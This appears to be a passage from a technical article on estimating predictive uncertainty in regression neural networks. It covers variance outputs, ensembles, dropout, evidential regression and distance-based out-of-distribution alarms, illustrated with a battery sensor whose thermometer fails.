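A short list of sensor values often shows no such trace. Suppose a temperature channel has a standard deviation of 1 when clean, and a faulty thermometer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both conditions are equally common, the chance that a reading came from the faulty thermometer is 47% for a reading at the average and 57% for one two standard deviations above it. Even a network trained on data from both thermometers could adjust its predicted variance only slightly based on one reading.

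A longer or more redundant input makes the noise detectable. A window of successive readings shows the jitter, and two thermometers on the same cell reveal an error when their readings differ. The network can use these signs only if it was trained on noisy examples. Results from image models therefore apply poorly to a virtual sensor that reads five numbers at a time, and better to one that reads a window of recent history.

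### Beyond the training data

Large errors can carry a reading outside the range of the training data, and there the variance output follows a simple rule. Start from a typical training input and move away from it in a fixed direction, with $t$ as the distance. The value entering each ReLU unit in the first layer changes steadily with $t$, so it crosses zero at most once. After the last crossing, the whole layer's output is a straight line in $t$, and the same argument then applies to the next layer. Far enough out, the raw value behind the variance output is

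$$z(t) = a + bt$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. With a softplus output, the variance $\ln(1+e^{z})$ eventually grows in a straight line if $b$ is positive, stays flat if $b$ is zero, and decays towards zero if $b$ is negative.

These cases lead to very different warnings. Suppose the raw value is 0 at some temperature near the edge of the data, which gives a variance of 0.69. If $b$ is 0.5 per degree, the variance 20 degrees further out is 10. If $b$ is −0.5, it is 0.00005, so the network's intervals are narrowest where it has the least data. An exponential output makes the contrast more extreme, with a variance of about 22,000 when $b$ is 0.5.

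The loss has no term for inputs beyond the data, so it does not penalise a wrong value of $b$ there. The slope results from the fit to the training points and the random starting weights. The predicted mean also becomes a straight line, so if the true function keeps curving, the mean's error grows with distance whether or not the predicted variance does.

*Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) shows the problem on 500 points from a wave whose height and noise both increase with $x$, for $x$ between 0 and 10. Within the data, the network's mean followed the wave almost perfectly, but its variance was much too small. The variance did not increase outside the data, where the mean was wrong.

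In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) measured how well the variance output separates familiar molecules from unfamiliar ones. They trained networks to predict ten properties of molecules in the QM9 collection, then mixed its test molecules with an equal number from another collection, Alchemy. With the ordinary loss, the AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.93, depending on the property. Across all the training methods that learn a variance for each input, the average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.97. The lowest figure varied widely between training runs, so it may not be truly worse than chance (0.5).

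The variance output thus rose on most of the unfamiliar molecules in most of these tests, and the rule for straight lines does not predict failure in every direction. But the tests all used the same molecules and differed only in the property and the training method. An engineer cannot infer from a good result on one target that the variance output will detect the same unfamiliar inputs when the network predicts a different target.

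Jordahn and colleagues also explain why a variance output cannot easily rise in every direction away from the data. The last step usually takes a weighted sum of the network's final features and applies softplus. If moving the features in one direction raises the variance, moving them in the opposite direction lowers it. The variance can therefore rise on all sides only if the earlier layers make every departure from the data move the features in the same direction, and fitting the training data does not require this.

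A classifier's confidence and decision depend on the same function, so if that function is smooth, confidence must be low for inputs near the boundary between classes. Two-output regression lacks this safeguard because the mean and variance are separate functions, and a smooth mean does not constrain the variance.

### Forcing the variance to a chosen value

Detlefsen and colleagues proposed to stop relying on extrapolation. Their network first summarises the training data by a set of representative points. For a new input, it finds the distance $\delta$ to the nearest of these points and computes

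$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \big(1-\nu(\delta)\big)\,s(x) + \nu(\delta)\,\eta$$

The weight $\nu$ increases smoothly from almost 0 at a representative point to 1 far away, so the variance shifts from the learned value to a preset value $\eta$. Training adjusts the width of this transition. If the width parameter is 1 °C, the weight is 0.001 at a representative point, 0.5 at a distance of 6.9 °C, and 0.999 at 13.8 °C.

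The rule makes the variance output depend explicitly on the input's distance from the training data. Sensor noise that leaves the reading among the training points therefore hardly changes $\nu$, and the variance stays close to $s(x)$ however wrong the reading is.

Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) object in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* that such rules are hard to tune and lack a principled basis. Hauberg also co-wrote the 2019 paper. A further objection is that the variance stays at the fixed ceiling $\eta$ far from the data, while a ReLU network's mean continues in a straight line, so its error can grow without limit. Detlefsen and colleagues modelled the rule on Gaussian processes, whose variance also returns to a preset level far from the data. However, a Gaussian process's mean returns to a preset value too, which keeps its errors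 in proportion to that variance if the preset values suit the problem.

Segonne and colleagues instead train the variance output where there are no data. They copy the training inputs, move the copies step by step towards regions where the estimated data density is low, and train the variance there towards a chosen level. This needs no target values, and it doesn't harm the mean, which has already been trained. In tests on synthetic data, the variance levelled off at an arbitrary constant without this step. Placing the artificial inputs just outside the data was enough to bring the variance to the chosen level further out as well.

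This replaces the hand-built transition with ordinary training, but someone must still choose the level. Segonne and colleagues matched it to the largest uncertainty in the data, which is modest for inputs where the mean could be wrong by any amount. The method also needs a good density estimate, because a poor one may place the artificial inputs where they are uninformative. The researchers saw no significant harm from this when they used cautious estimates.

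### Variance collapse

Even on familiar inputs, faulty training can spoil $s$. A network with enough parameters can pass through every training target exactly, noise included. Write $r$ for the error $y - \mu(x)$ at one training point. The loss at that point changes with the predicted variance at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - r^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

When $r$ reaches zero, the rate is $1/(2\sigma^2)$. This is always positive, so training keeps lowering the variance, and lowers it faster as the variance shrinks. On new data the errors return to their normal size, and the predicted variance is far too small.

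The effect can be very large. In the QM9 experiments by Jordahn and colleagues, one network predicted the energy of a molecule's highest occupied orbital. With the ordinary loss, its average negative log-likelihood on test molecules was 281, which implies errors of roughly 24 predicted standard deviations. Multiplying all the variances by a single constant, fitted on 10,000 molecules held out of training, reduced the figure to −1.94. Nine of the ten properties showed a similar drop. The effect was slight for the networks trained on two tabular datasets, probably because their training stopped before they fitted every point.

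Rescaling the collapsed variances by a constant factor repaired most of the damage, and the corrected 90% intervals covered 93.7% of the targets on average across 13 prediction tasks. This means the collapsed variances often still ranked the predictions correctly. An alarm that compares each variance with a threshold set on fresh data could therefore keep working after a collapse, even though uncorrected intervals from the same output would be useless. The correction uses data with the same noise as the training set, so its scale is right for normal operation but not for a failing sensor.

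Weight penalties are another remedy. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, used separate networks for the mean and the variance and penalised large weights in each. The variance collapsed when the penalty on the mean network was too weak, but when it was slightly too strong, the mean became a flat line and the variance network modelled all remaining variation as noise. The shift between these failures was abrupt when the total penalty was weak. Good fits lay between these extremes, with enough penalty on both networks.

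If a network's mean output is flat, its predictions don't depend on the thermometer, so thermometer noise cannot make them worse. Its wide intervals may also have perfect coverage. The network would therefore score well on a test that measured only coverage under noise, even though it had learned nothing about the battery's charge.

Wong-Toi and colleagues derived the same pattern from equations that describe the mean and variance as smooth functions, without reference to any particular network. They used this result to reduce the search for good penalties from two settings to one, and they report better calibration on standard datasets and a large climate dataset. Jordahn and colleagues doubt that restraining the mean is the right approach, because very large networks often predict best after fitting every training point, and tuning penalties at that scale takes a lot of computation.

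### Poor fits that pass for noise

The opposite fault is a predicted variance that is too large. Nix and Weigend noticed that a network hardly learns from examples to which it has assigned a large variance. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that this problem can persist almost indefinitely. They used an easy problem, a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error alone fitted the wave in 100,000 updates. A network trained on the negative log-likelihood had still not fitted part of it after 10 million updates, and predicted a large variance there.

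The mechanism reinforces itself. Early in training, the network finds roughly the best straight line through the wave and a variance that matches the errors. Errors above and below the line balance, so training does little to bend it. When one part of the wave begins to fit, its variance shrinks and its examples gain influence at the expense of the rest. Seitzer and colleagues express this influence as the chance of drawing each example for training. In the poorly fitted part, that chance fell from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred thousand.

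Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by the predicted variance raised to a power $\beta$, and treat this factor as a constant when computing the updates. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the loss unchanged, while $\beta = 1$ trains the mean exactly as squared error would. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.01 in one region and 0.3 in another, an error in the first has 900 times the influence of an equal error in the second when $\beta$ is 0, 30 times when it is 0.5, and the same influence when it is 1. They found that 0.5 generally gave the best balance between accuracy and likelihood.

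The large variance over the missing part of the wave correctly indicates that the errors there are large. But it also makes the target look unpredictable when the network has only failed to learn it. In a dataset of simulated objects sliding and colliding, the ordinary loss ignored the examples with physical interactions, which mattered most. An engineer who attributes the variance to the process may look for a better sensor when longer or different training would solve the problem.

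Researchers disagree about how common this fault is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* describes joint training of mean and variance as known to be unstable. The networks in that 2025 paper output $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$ instead, which is meant to stabilise training. Jordahn and colleagues found similar accuracy with the ordinary loss, this alternative and the $\beta$-weighted loss. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the likelihood on held-out data was best, before the network had finished learning the mean. Early stopping cannot explain the fault in the sine wave example, where training ran for 10 million updates. The fault is therefore real, but large networks trained on ordinary data often seem to avoid it.

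### Fitting the variance separately

If the mean and variance interfere with each other, they can be trained in turn. Detlefsen and colleagues do this because the mean could pass exactly through a single observation, which therefore gives no information about the variance unless the mean is known. They also draw training examples in groups of neighbours, so that each update to the variance uses several nearby errors. The full method, which includes the rule for distant inputs, had the best likelihood on 10 of 13 standard datasets.

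Jordahn and colleagues go further and fit the variance without changing the mean. They train a network on squared error, freeze it, and fit small variance outputs to the features of several layers, using examples held out from the mean's training. The mean's errors on these examples have their normal size, so the variance cannot collapse. The method is close to the second stage of Nix and Weigend's procedure, without the joint training at the end. It matched or beat the jointly trained networks on most tasks, and on one QM9 property 200 held-out molecules were enough to beat them. It also works on models that are impractical to retrain. Compared with a constant variance, it improved the negative log-likelihood of two large pretrained models of molecular energy from 0.29 to −1.36 and from −0.35 to −1.94.

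Freezing the mean risks losing information that the variance output needs. Suppose one input channel determines the average of the target and a second determines only its noise. Training a network for the mean alone does not push it to keep the second channel in its features, so noise on that channel would not change the variance predicted from them. Jordahn and colleagues tested for this loss by putting a more flexible variance output on the final features. That output recovered the performance of the best earlier layer on 10 of 13 tasks, so the final features usually still contained the information, but in a form that a weighted sum could not use.

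For four of the QM9 energy properties, only the separately fitted outputs gave variances that changed usefully from one familiar molecule to another. The jointly trained networks gave nearly constant variances. But networks trained with the ordinary loss were better at detecting unfamiliar molecules, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.93 on these properties, compared with 0.71 to 0.72 for the separately fitted ensemble. An engineer who chooses a training method by its likelihood on ordinary test data may therefore end up with the worse detector of unfamiliar inputs.

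Separate training does not require entirely separate networks, and using them may even be a disadvantage. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025) compared designs for predicting how much a radio signal weakens on its way to a receiver. Across 60 training runs, a network that shared its layers between mean and variance had an average validation loss of 3.37, against 3.46 for two independent networks. The independent design also varied about ten times as much from run to run. According to the paper, serving both purposes keeps the shared layers from specialising too much.

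### Outliers and t-distributed outputs

A few extreme targets can also inflate the variance. A Gaussian gives very low probability to values far from its mean, so the network has to widen it considerably to accommodate them, which also widens the intervals for ordinary cases. *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025), a successor to the composite study, replaces the Gaussian with Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails. The network gets a third output, the degrees of freedom, which controls how heavy the tails are. At high values the distribution is practically Gaussian.

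One test used a straight line with noise that grew with $x$ and extra noise on a tenth of the points. The nominal 90% intervals from the t-distribution network and the Gaussian network each covered 95% of the test targets. The t-distribution intervals were 18% narrower, with an average width of 5.20 compared with 6.36 for the Gaussian.

The differences on real data were much larger. For concrete strength, where the targets span about 80 units, the median interval width ranged from 130 to 171 for the Gaussian networks and from 19 to 35 for the t-distributed ones, depending on the number of hidden units. Neither kind consistently reached 90% coverage. On a dataset of student performance scores between 10 and 100, the average width was 198 for the smallest Gaussian network and 6.8 for the smallest t-distributed network, both with about 90% coverage.

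Heavy tails cannot explain a gap that large. Scores between 10 and 100 have a standard deviation of at most 45, so even a network that predicted the same Gaussian for every input would need intervals no wider than 148. The Gaussian networks had evidently trained badly. A larger one, with three hidden layers of 32 units, reduced the width to 9.0 at almost the same coverage. The Gaussian networks' exponential variance output probably widened the intervals further, since it turns a moderate error in the raw value into a huge variance. Some of the intervals for concrete reached almost 1,000.

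The 18% reduction is therefore a fairer estimate of the t-distribution's benefit when both networks train properly. Pourkamali-Anaraki did not add noise to the inputs in any of these tests. Heavier tails would cover some of the large errors that a failing sensor causes, but the width of the distribution still depends only on the sensor's reading.

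## Disagreement among several trained networks

An engineer who has trained one battery network can train four more on the same data, starting each from different random weights, and compare their predictions. Where there are training examples, all five networks fit the same targets, so their predicted means are close. Training doesn't make the networks agree at temperatures missing from the data, so their predictions there depend on their starting weights. Each ReLU network follows a straight line beyond the data, with its own slope. If these slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points per degree, the predicted charges have a standard deviation of about 5 points ten degrees beyond the data and about 10 points twenty degrees beyond it.

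Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, combined this ensemble spread with the variance output. They treated $M$ networks as an equal mixture of Gaussians, which has the mean and variance

$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\big)^2$$

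The ensemble's predicted variance is the average of the networks' variance outputs plus the variance of their mean predictions. "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" recommends five networks and reports that random starting weights and a random order of examples made them differ enough. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, drawn with replacement, made the results worse, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and each network therefore learns from less data.

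Suppose the true temperature is 20 °C and the true charge is 62%. The table gives the outputs of five networks for a correct reading and for a faulty reading of 55 °C, far above any training temperature.

| Network | Mean at 20 °C | Variance at 20 °C | Mean at 55 °C | Variance at 55 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6 | 3.8 | 48 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 4.1 | 66 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 61.9 | 4.0 | 57 | 4.4 |
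| 4 | 62.4 | 4.2 | 71 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 61.8 | 3.9 | 53 | 4.3 |
| Average | 62.0 | 4.0 | 59 | 5.0 |

At 20 °C the spread of the means is 0.09, so the total variance is 4.09 and the 90% interval is 62 ± 3.3. At 55 °C the average variance output is only slightly higher, but the spread is 70.8, which brings the total variance to 75.8. The interval is then 59 ± 14.3, which still contains the true charge, whereas network 1 alone would have given 48 ± 2.9.

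Five networks give only a rough estimate of the spread. Dividing by $M$ makes the estimate too small on average, and dividing by $M-1$ would raise it from 70.8 to 88.5. Chance has a larger effect than the choice of divisor. If the networks' predictions are Gaussian, the estimated spread has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, which is 71% for five networks, 47% for ten and 14% for a hundred. With a small ensemble, an alarm with a fixed threshold will therefore be erratic for inputs whose spread is close to the threshold. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) varied the size of an ensemble that predicts atomic energies and forces from 3 to 30 models. The share of unfamiliar structures it flagged became consistent only with at least ten models, which is twice the usual number.

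The spread is also a poor substitute for the variance output. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on 20 points from $y = x^3$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. Networks trained on squared error alone, with their spread as the only measure of uncertainty, did worse than networks that also learned a variance. Combining several variance-learning networks helped most far from the data. This was a visual comparison on one small example, but the result agrees with the formula, because the spread of the means leaves out the target noise.

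### When input noise raises the spread

Like the variance output, the ensemble spread is a fixed function of the reading, so it can rise with input noise only if the noise moves readings to values where the networks disagree more.

Near familiar data, each network's mean is close to a straight line. If the sensor's error has variance $s^2$, the average rise in the spread is then

$$s^2 \, \mathrm{Var}_m(\mu_m')$$

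where $\mu_m'$ is the slope of network $m$ and the variance runs over the networks. The squared error of the ensemble's prediction grows by $s^2$ times the square of the average slope. So the error depends on how steep the networks are, and the spread on how much they differ in steepness. Suppose the average slope is 0.5 points per degree, the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 4 °C. The noise adds 4 to the squared error and 0.006 to the spread.

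The same thing happens with a single faulty reading. If the thermometer reads 28 °C instead of 20 °C, and 28 °C is an ordinary temperature, all five networks' predictions rise by about 4 points. The interval becomes 66 ± 3.3 and misses the true charge of 62, but the spread among the predictions gives no warning.

Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, tested both familiar and unfamiliar noise on the same kind of task, estimating the brightness of an event in a synthetic image of 40 by 40 pixels. They used Flipout to train a single Bayesian network with a variance output. Each weight in the network has its own Gaussian distribution, so drawing the weights 100 times gives 100 predictions for one image. The spread of these predictions serves the same purpose as ensemble spread.

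In the test with familiar noise, the 15,000 training images covered the full range of background noise levels. On test images, the variance output rose with the noise while the spread stayed roughly constant. The one exception was an unexplained high variance output for images with almost no noise. In the test with unfamiliar noise, random pixels were turned black or white, which never happened in the training images. The spread rose as more pixels were corrupted.

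An alarm set at the 95th percentile of the spread in the networks' predictions on clean images caught more of the corrupted images as the corruption increased. It was less sensitive to images blended with ordinary photographs, and missed at least 30% of them even at strong blends. More training data improved detection of both kinds of change.

An alarm based only on the spread of the networks' predictions can therefore stop responding to noise when an engineer adds noisy examples to the training set. For images, the variance output responds instead. But a single temperature reading rarely reveals how noisy it is, and when it doesn't, neither signal responds to ordinary amounts of noise.

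### Errors that all the networks share

An exact identity limits what any ensemble can reveal. If $f$ is the correct value at an input, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - f)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2 + (\mu_* - f)^2$$

The average squared error of the individual networks is the ensemble spread plus the squared error of their average. In the table's 55 °C example, that is 70.8 + 9 = 79.8. The spread contains no information about the second term, which is the squared error of the prediction the operator receives. Networks with the same design and training data can easily be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement then looks like evidence that the prediction is accurate.

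Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, found such errors in simulations of carbon. Their networks predict the energy of a group of atoms, replacing a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. The researchers used about 4,300 atomic arrangements of graphene, graphite and diamond to train four ensembles of 100 networks each. Depending on the ensemble, the networks differed in their resampled training data, their random starting weights, which units were switched off, or the stage of a single training run at which the researchers saved them.

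They then stretched and compressed each crystal by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with the quantum-mechanical ones. For graphene and graphite near their natural size, the correct energies fell within one standard deviation of the ensemble's mean. For diamond, most fell outside that band, whereas a perfect one would miss only about a third. Under stretching, diamond's predicted energy also flattened where it should have risen. The training set included diamond, so checking the type of material would have given no warning, but the atomic arrangements in the test hardly overlapped with those in training.

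In all four ensembles, the spread rose slightly at the edge of the data, more slowly than the error, and then levelled off or fell as the error kept growing. For graphene and graphite, this became visible only when the range extended to 20%. SchNet, a network of a different design, also gave overconfident predictions, and its spread levelled off in some cases.

The main networks used the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out for large inputs, so the straight-line rule for ReLU networks does not apply. Far from the data, each network's output could approach a constant, and the spread would stop growing. Kurniawan and colleagues looked for this flattening and found it under extreme compression, where the spread was low. But they also found it at the crystal's natural size, inside the training data, so flattening alone cannot explain the low spread. They conclude that a large spread can be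 a sign that a network is extrapolating, but does not measure how far.

The type of ensemble made less difference than the choice of crystal. On familiar data, resampling gave the strongest correlation between spread and error, but the spread was often too small. The paper attributes this to the training data, which came from successive moments of the same simulations, so different resamples contained nearly the same information. Resampling individual readings from a battery log would have the same weakness. Ensembles built from random starts and from saved training stages performed almost alike, although saved stages need only one training run.

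### Monte Carlo dropout

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, which Monte Carlo dropout avoids. Dropout switches off each unit with a fixed probability $p$ at every training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times, and using the variance of the outputs as the epistemic uncertainty.

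For dropout in front of the last layer, the variance can be worked out. Let unit $j$ have activation $h_j(x)$ and output weight $w_j$, with the remaining units scaled up by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average unchanged. The variance across runs is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2\,h_j(x)^2$$

The variance from dropout depends on how strongly the units respond to the input. It has no term for the number of nearby training examples, and it rises away from the data only if the activations grow there. The dropout probability $p$ is usually chosen in advance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object on these grounds to interpreting dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, because uncertainty about the weights has to depend on the data.

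The choice of dropout rate $p$ mattered in the carbon study. When Kurniawan and colleagues raised $p$ above 0.1, the uncertainty for stretched diamond grew and came closer to the error, but the uncertainty for compressed diamond hardly changed. At $p = 0.8$, the network could no longer learn and predicted almost the same energy everywhere. At $p = 0.1$, the uncertainties on familiar data matched or exceeded the average error, so good results on familiar data did not indicate how dropout would perform on compressed crystals.

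### Telling the network how noisy its input is

If an ordinary reading doesn't show how noisy it is, an engineer could supply the noise level separately. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich tried this in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*. Their networks have two inputs, one for the measured value and one for its standard deviation, which pass through separate layers before joining. They trained most networks at one noise level, then raised the standard deviation given as the second input and checked whether the output uncertainty also rose.

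The regression test used 1,000 points from $x\sin(x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 10, with noise added to the targets and a training noise level of 0.2. It covered an ensemble, dropout, Flipout, and DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of whole units. The ensemble responded most clearly, and its standard deviation grew steadily with the stated noise. Dropout and DropConnect gave large uncertainties that did not change with the stated noise. Flipout responded mostly by shifting its predicted mean, which an operator could not recognise as a warning.

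This account comes from the paper's text, but one figure caption lists ensembles and dropout as the most sensitive methods and adds that this agrees with the classification results. Dropout was insensitive in those results, so "dropout" is probably a slip for "Flipout". Another caption describes Flipout as barely sensitive, which is compatible with the text if the caption refers only to the standard deviation. The text and both captions agree about ensembles.

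One classification test was to separate points on two interlocking half-circles, with a training noise level of 0.2 and test levels up to 2. The other was to recognise items of clothing in small images, with a training level of 0.1 and test levels up to 0.3. In both, confidence fell clearly for ensembles and Flipout as the stated noise rose, but stayed high for most other methods.

Training on several noise levels gives the network a chance to learn what the second input means. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich tested this remedy only on the half-circles, with up to five levels between 0 and 0.8. Most methods instead learned to ignore the stated noise and remained confident at every level. The paper is again inconsistent about the exception, which is Flipout in the text and ensembles in the caption.

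The way the noise was simulated probably explains this result. The paper describes the first input as the original, uncorrupted value and the second as random numbers drawn with the stated standard deviation, not the standard deviation itself. A larger second input therefore did not go with a less accurate first input, so training to minimise the loss would lead a network to ignore the second input. The ensembles' response can then be explained without assuming that they had learned what noise means. A test level of 2 produces numbers ten times larger than a training level of 0.2, so the second input was out of distribution and the networks' predictions disagreed.

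The networks in the regression test had a single output and no variance output, so the only measure of uncertainty was the spread of their predictions. A variance output could learn the effect of the stated noise if the training readings were corrupted by that amount. The study did not test that design, so its negative results do not count against it.

### Weights that depend on the input

In *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, Haq (2025) tries to make the spread of a single network's predictions depend directly on the input. A small auxiliary network reads the input and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every weight of the main network. Drawing the weights repeatedly gives a set of predictions, whose variance is the uncertainty signal. Each layer's weights depend on the original input in one variant and on the previous layer's output in the other. The training loss combines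 the negative log-likelihood with a penalty that keeps the weight distributions close to a standard Gaussian.

Ideally, these distributions would widen far from the data. But the loss, including its penalty, is computed only on the training inputs, so it does not require them to widen elsewhere.

In the tests, the networks learned simple curves on a central interval and then made predictions outside it. On a sine wave, the variance of the input-based variant rose by 3.4 on average outside the interval, while the squared error rose by 310. A revised version of the paper reports increases of 1,436 and 3,705 for the same task. In both versions, the variance rose much less than the error. However, the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.93 in the first version, so the variance could still have helped an operator decide which predictions to check first.

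On smoother curves and on real datasets, variance and error rose almost equally, which Haq presents as good calibration. However, the revised paper defines the error as the average squared error of the individual random predictions. By the identity for ensembles, this equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean prediction, so a larger variance also raises the error. On a power-plant dataset, the variance of the input-based variant rose by 2.9 and this error by 3.4. The squared error of the mean prediction therefore rose by only about 0.5, roughly a sixth of the rise in variance.

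The comparison with ordinary ensembles is also weak evidence. On the same dataset, the ensemble's variance rose by only 0.002 while its error rose by 0.071, so it was badly overconfident. But Haq limited every method to about 1,000 parameters and a fixed number of updates. The ensemble divided both among ten members, so each had only about 100 parameters and a tenth of the updates.

### Evidential regression

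*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) promises both kinds of uncertainty from one network and one pass, without random draws. The network has four outputs, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a distribution over the possible means and variances of the target. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the two uncertainties are

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

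*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) concludes that the method is a heuristic and not an exact measure of uncertainty. One reason is that the likelihood used in training, as described in *DeepUQ* (2024), is a Student's t-distribution that depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha = 3$, setting $\beta = 1$ and $\nu = 1$ gives an aleatoric and an epistemic variance of 0.5 each, while $\beta = 1.5$ and $\nu = 3$ gives 0.75 and 0.25. Both pairs give the same likelihood for any target.

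The data can therefore determine the total variance but not how much of it is epistemic, no matter how many examples there are. The original method adds a penalty on confident errors, which can determine the epistemic share. That share then depends on how heavily the engineer weights the penalty, so a rise in the epistemic output is not by itself evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

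## Distance of an input from the training data

An engineer can compare a new reading with the training readings without running the battery network. If the training temperatures average 15 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C, a reading of 55 °C is five standard deviations from the mean and can trigger an alarm whatever charge the network predicts. With several channels, an engineer can measure distance from the training data in more than one way, and the results conflict for some inputs.

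### Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and density

The squared Mahalanobis distance of an input $x$ depends only on the mean $m$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the training inputs:

$$D^2(x) = (x-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-m)$$

With one channel, $D$ is the number of standard deviations between the input and the training mean. With several uncorrelated channels, $D^2$ is the sum of the squares of these numbers, one per channel. If channels are correlated, a departure from the mean that breaks the correlation gives a larger $D$ than a departure of the same size that follows it. The average of $D^2$ over the training data equals the number of channels.

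A mean and a covariance describe a single elliptical cloud, which fits some training data badly. If half of the training drives took place near 0 °C and the other half near 30 °C, the mean is 15 °C. A reading of 15 °C then has a distance of zero, even though none occurred in training. The nearest-neighbour distance, measured from $x$ to the closest or $k$-th closest training input, would be large for this reading. Engineers usually rescale every channel to the same spread before computing this distance, because otherwise the channel with the largest numbers dominates. The nearest-neighbour method requires storing the training data and searching it for every prediction.

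A third option is to fit a probability density $p(x)$ to the training inputs and use $-\ln p(x)$ as the score, so that inputs in sparse regions score high. If the fitted density is a single Gaussian, the score is $D^2/2$ plus a constant, where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance, so it ranks inputs exactly as $D$ does. A more flexible density can represent separate clusters and curved shapes, but it needs more training data.

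An alarm also needs a threshold. For Gaussian inputs with ten channels, $D^2$ exceeds 18.3 on 5% of ordinary readings. In *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, Sjögren and Trygg (2021) say the Gaussian assumption may be too strong, and instead compare each new distance with those of held-out examples. An alarm set at the 95th percentile of those distances fires on about 5% of ordinary inputs, whatever their distribution.

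### The response to noise

Let $x^*$ be the clean input and $\delta$ the sensor's error, with mean zero and covariance $\Gamma$. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

$$D^2(x^*+\delta) = D^2(x^*) + 2(x^*-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta + \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The middle term averages to zero if the error is independent of the clean input, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2(x^*+\delta)] = D^2(x^*) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Gamma)$$

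For uncorrelated channels, the last term is the noise variance divided by the training variance, summed over the channels. The formula is exact for noise of any size. Adding noise always raises this average, whereas it can lower the average variance output. If the training readings were already noisy, $\Sigma$ includes that noise, and only the increase in $\Gamma$ since training raises the average distance.

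The rise can still be hard to see in a single reading. For example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ten independent Gaussian channels, each with a standard deviation of 1, raises the mean squared distance from 10 to 12.5. But $D^2$ already has a standard deviation of 4.5 among clean readings, so an alarm that fires on 5% of clean readings fires on only 14.6% of noisy ones. The rise is easier to see in an average, because the mean of $D^2$ over 100 independent noisy readings has a standard deviation of only about 0.6. Successive readings from a battery are correlated, so an engineer would need more than 100 of them.

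Clean channels can make a failing one hard to detect. The strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark by Brandt and colleagues has a standard deviation of 3. When it corrupts one of the ten channels, the mean squared distance rises from 10 to 19, but the 5% alarm fires on only about 37% of the readings.

Distance is far more sensitive to independent noise when channels are correlated. Suppose two thermometers on the same battery have standardised readings with a correlation of 0.99. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each raises the mean squared distance from 2 to about 3, whereas the rise would be 0.02 if the readings were uncorrelated. The rise is larger because the difference between the two clean readings has a standard deviation of only 0.14, and the noise adds an error of about that size. An alarm set to fire on 5% of clean pairs fires on about 14% of these noisy pairs,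 even though each reading looks ordinary on its own. If a faulty voltage supply gives both thermometers the same error, the difference between them doesn't change, and the mean squared distance rises by only 0.01.

Noise raises the expected squared distance to any one training input by $\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma)$, so it raises the expected squared distance to the nearest one by at most that much. The distance to the nearest one may hardly rise at all. With thousands of training temperatures between 0 and 30 °C, if a thermometer reads 25 °C when the true temperature is 15 °C, both values are close to a training temperature.

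### What distance leaves out

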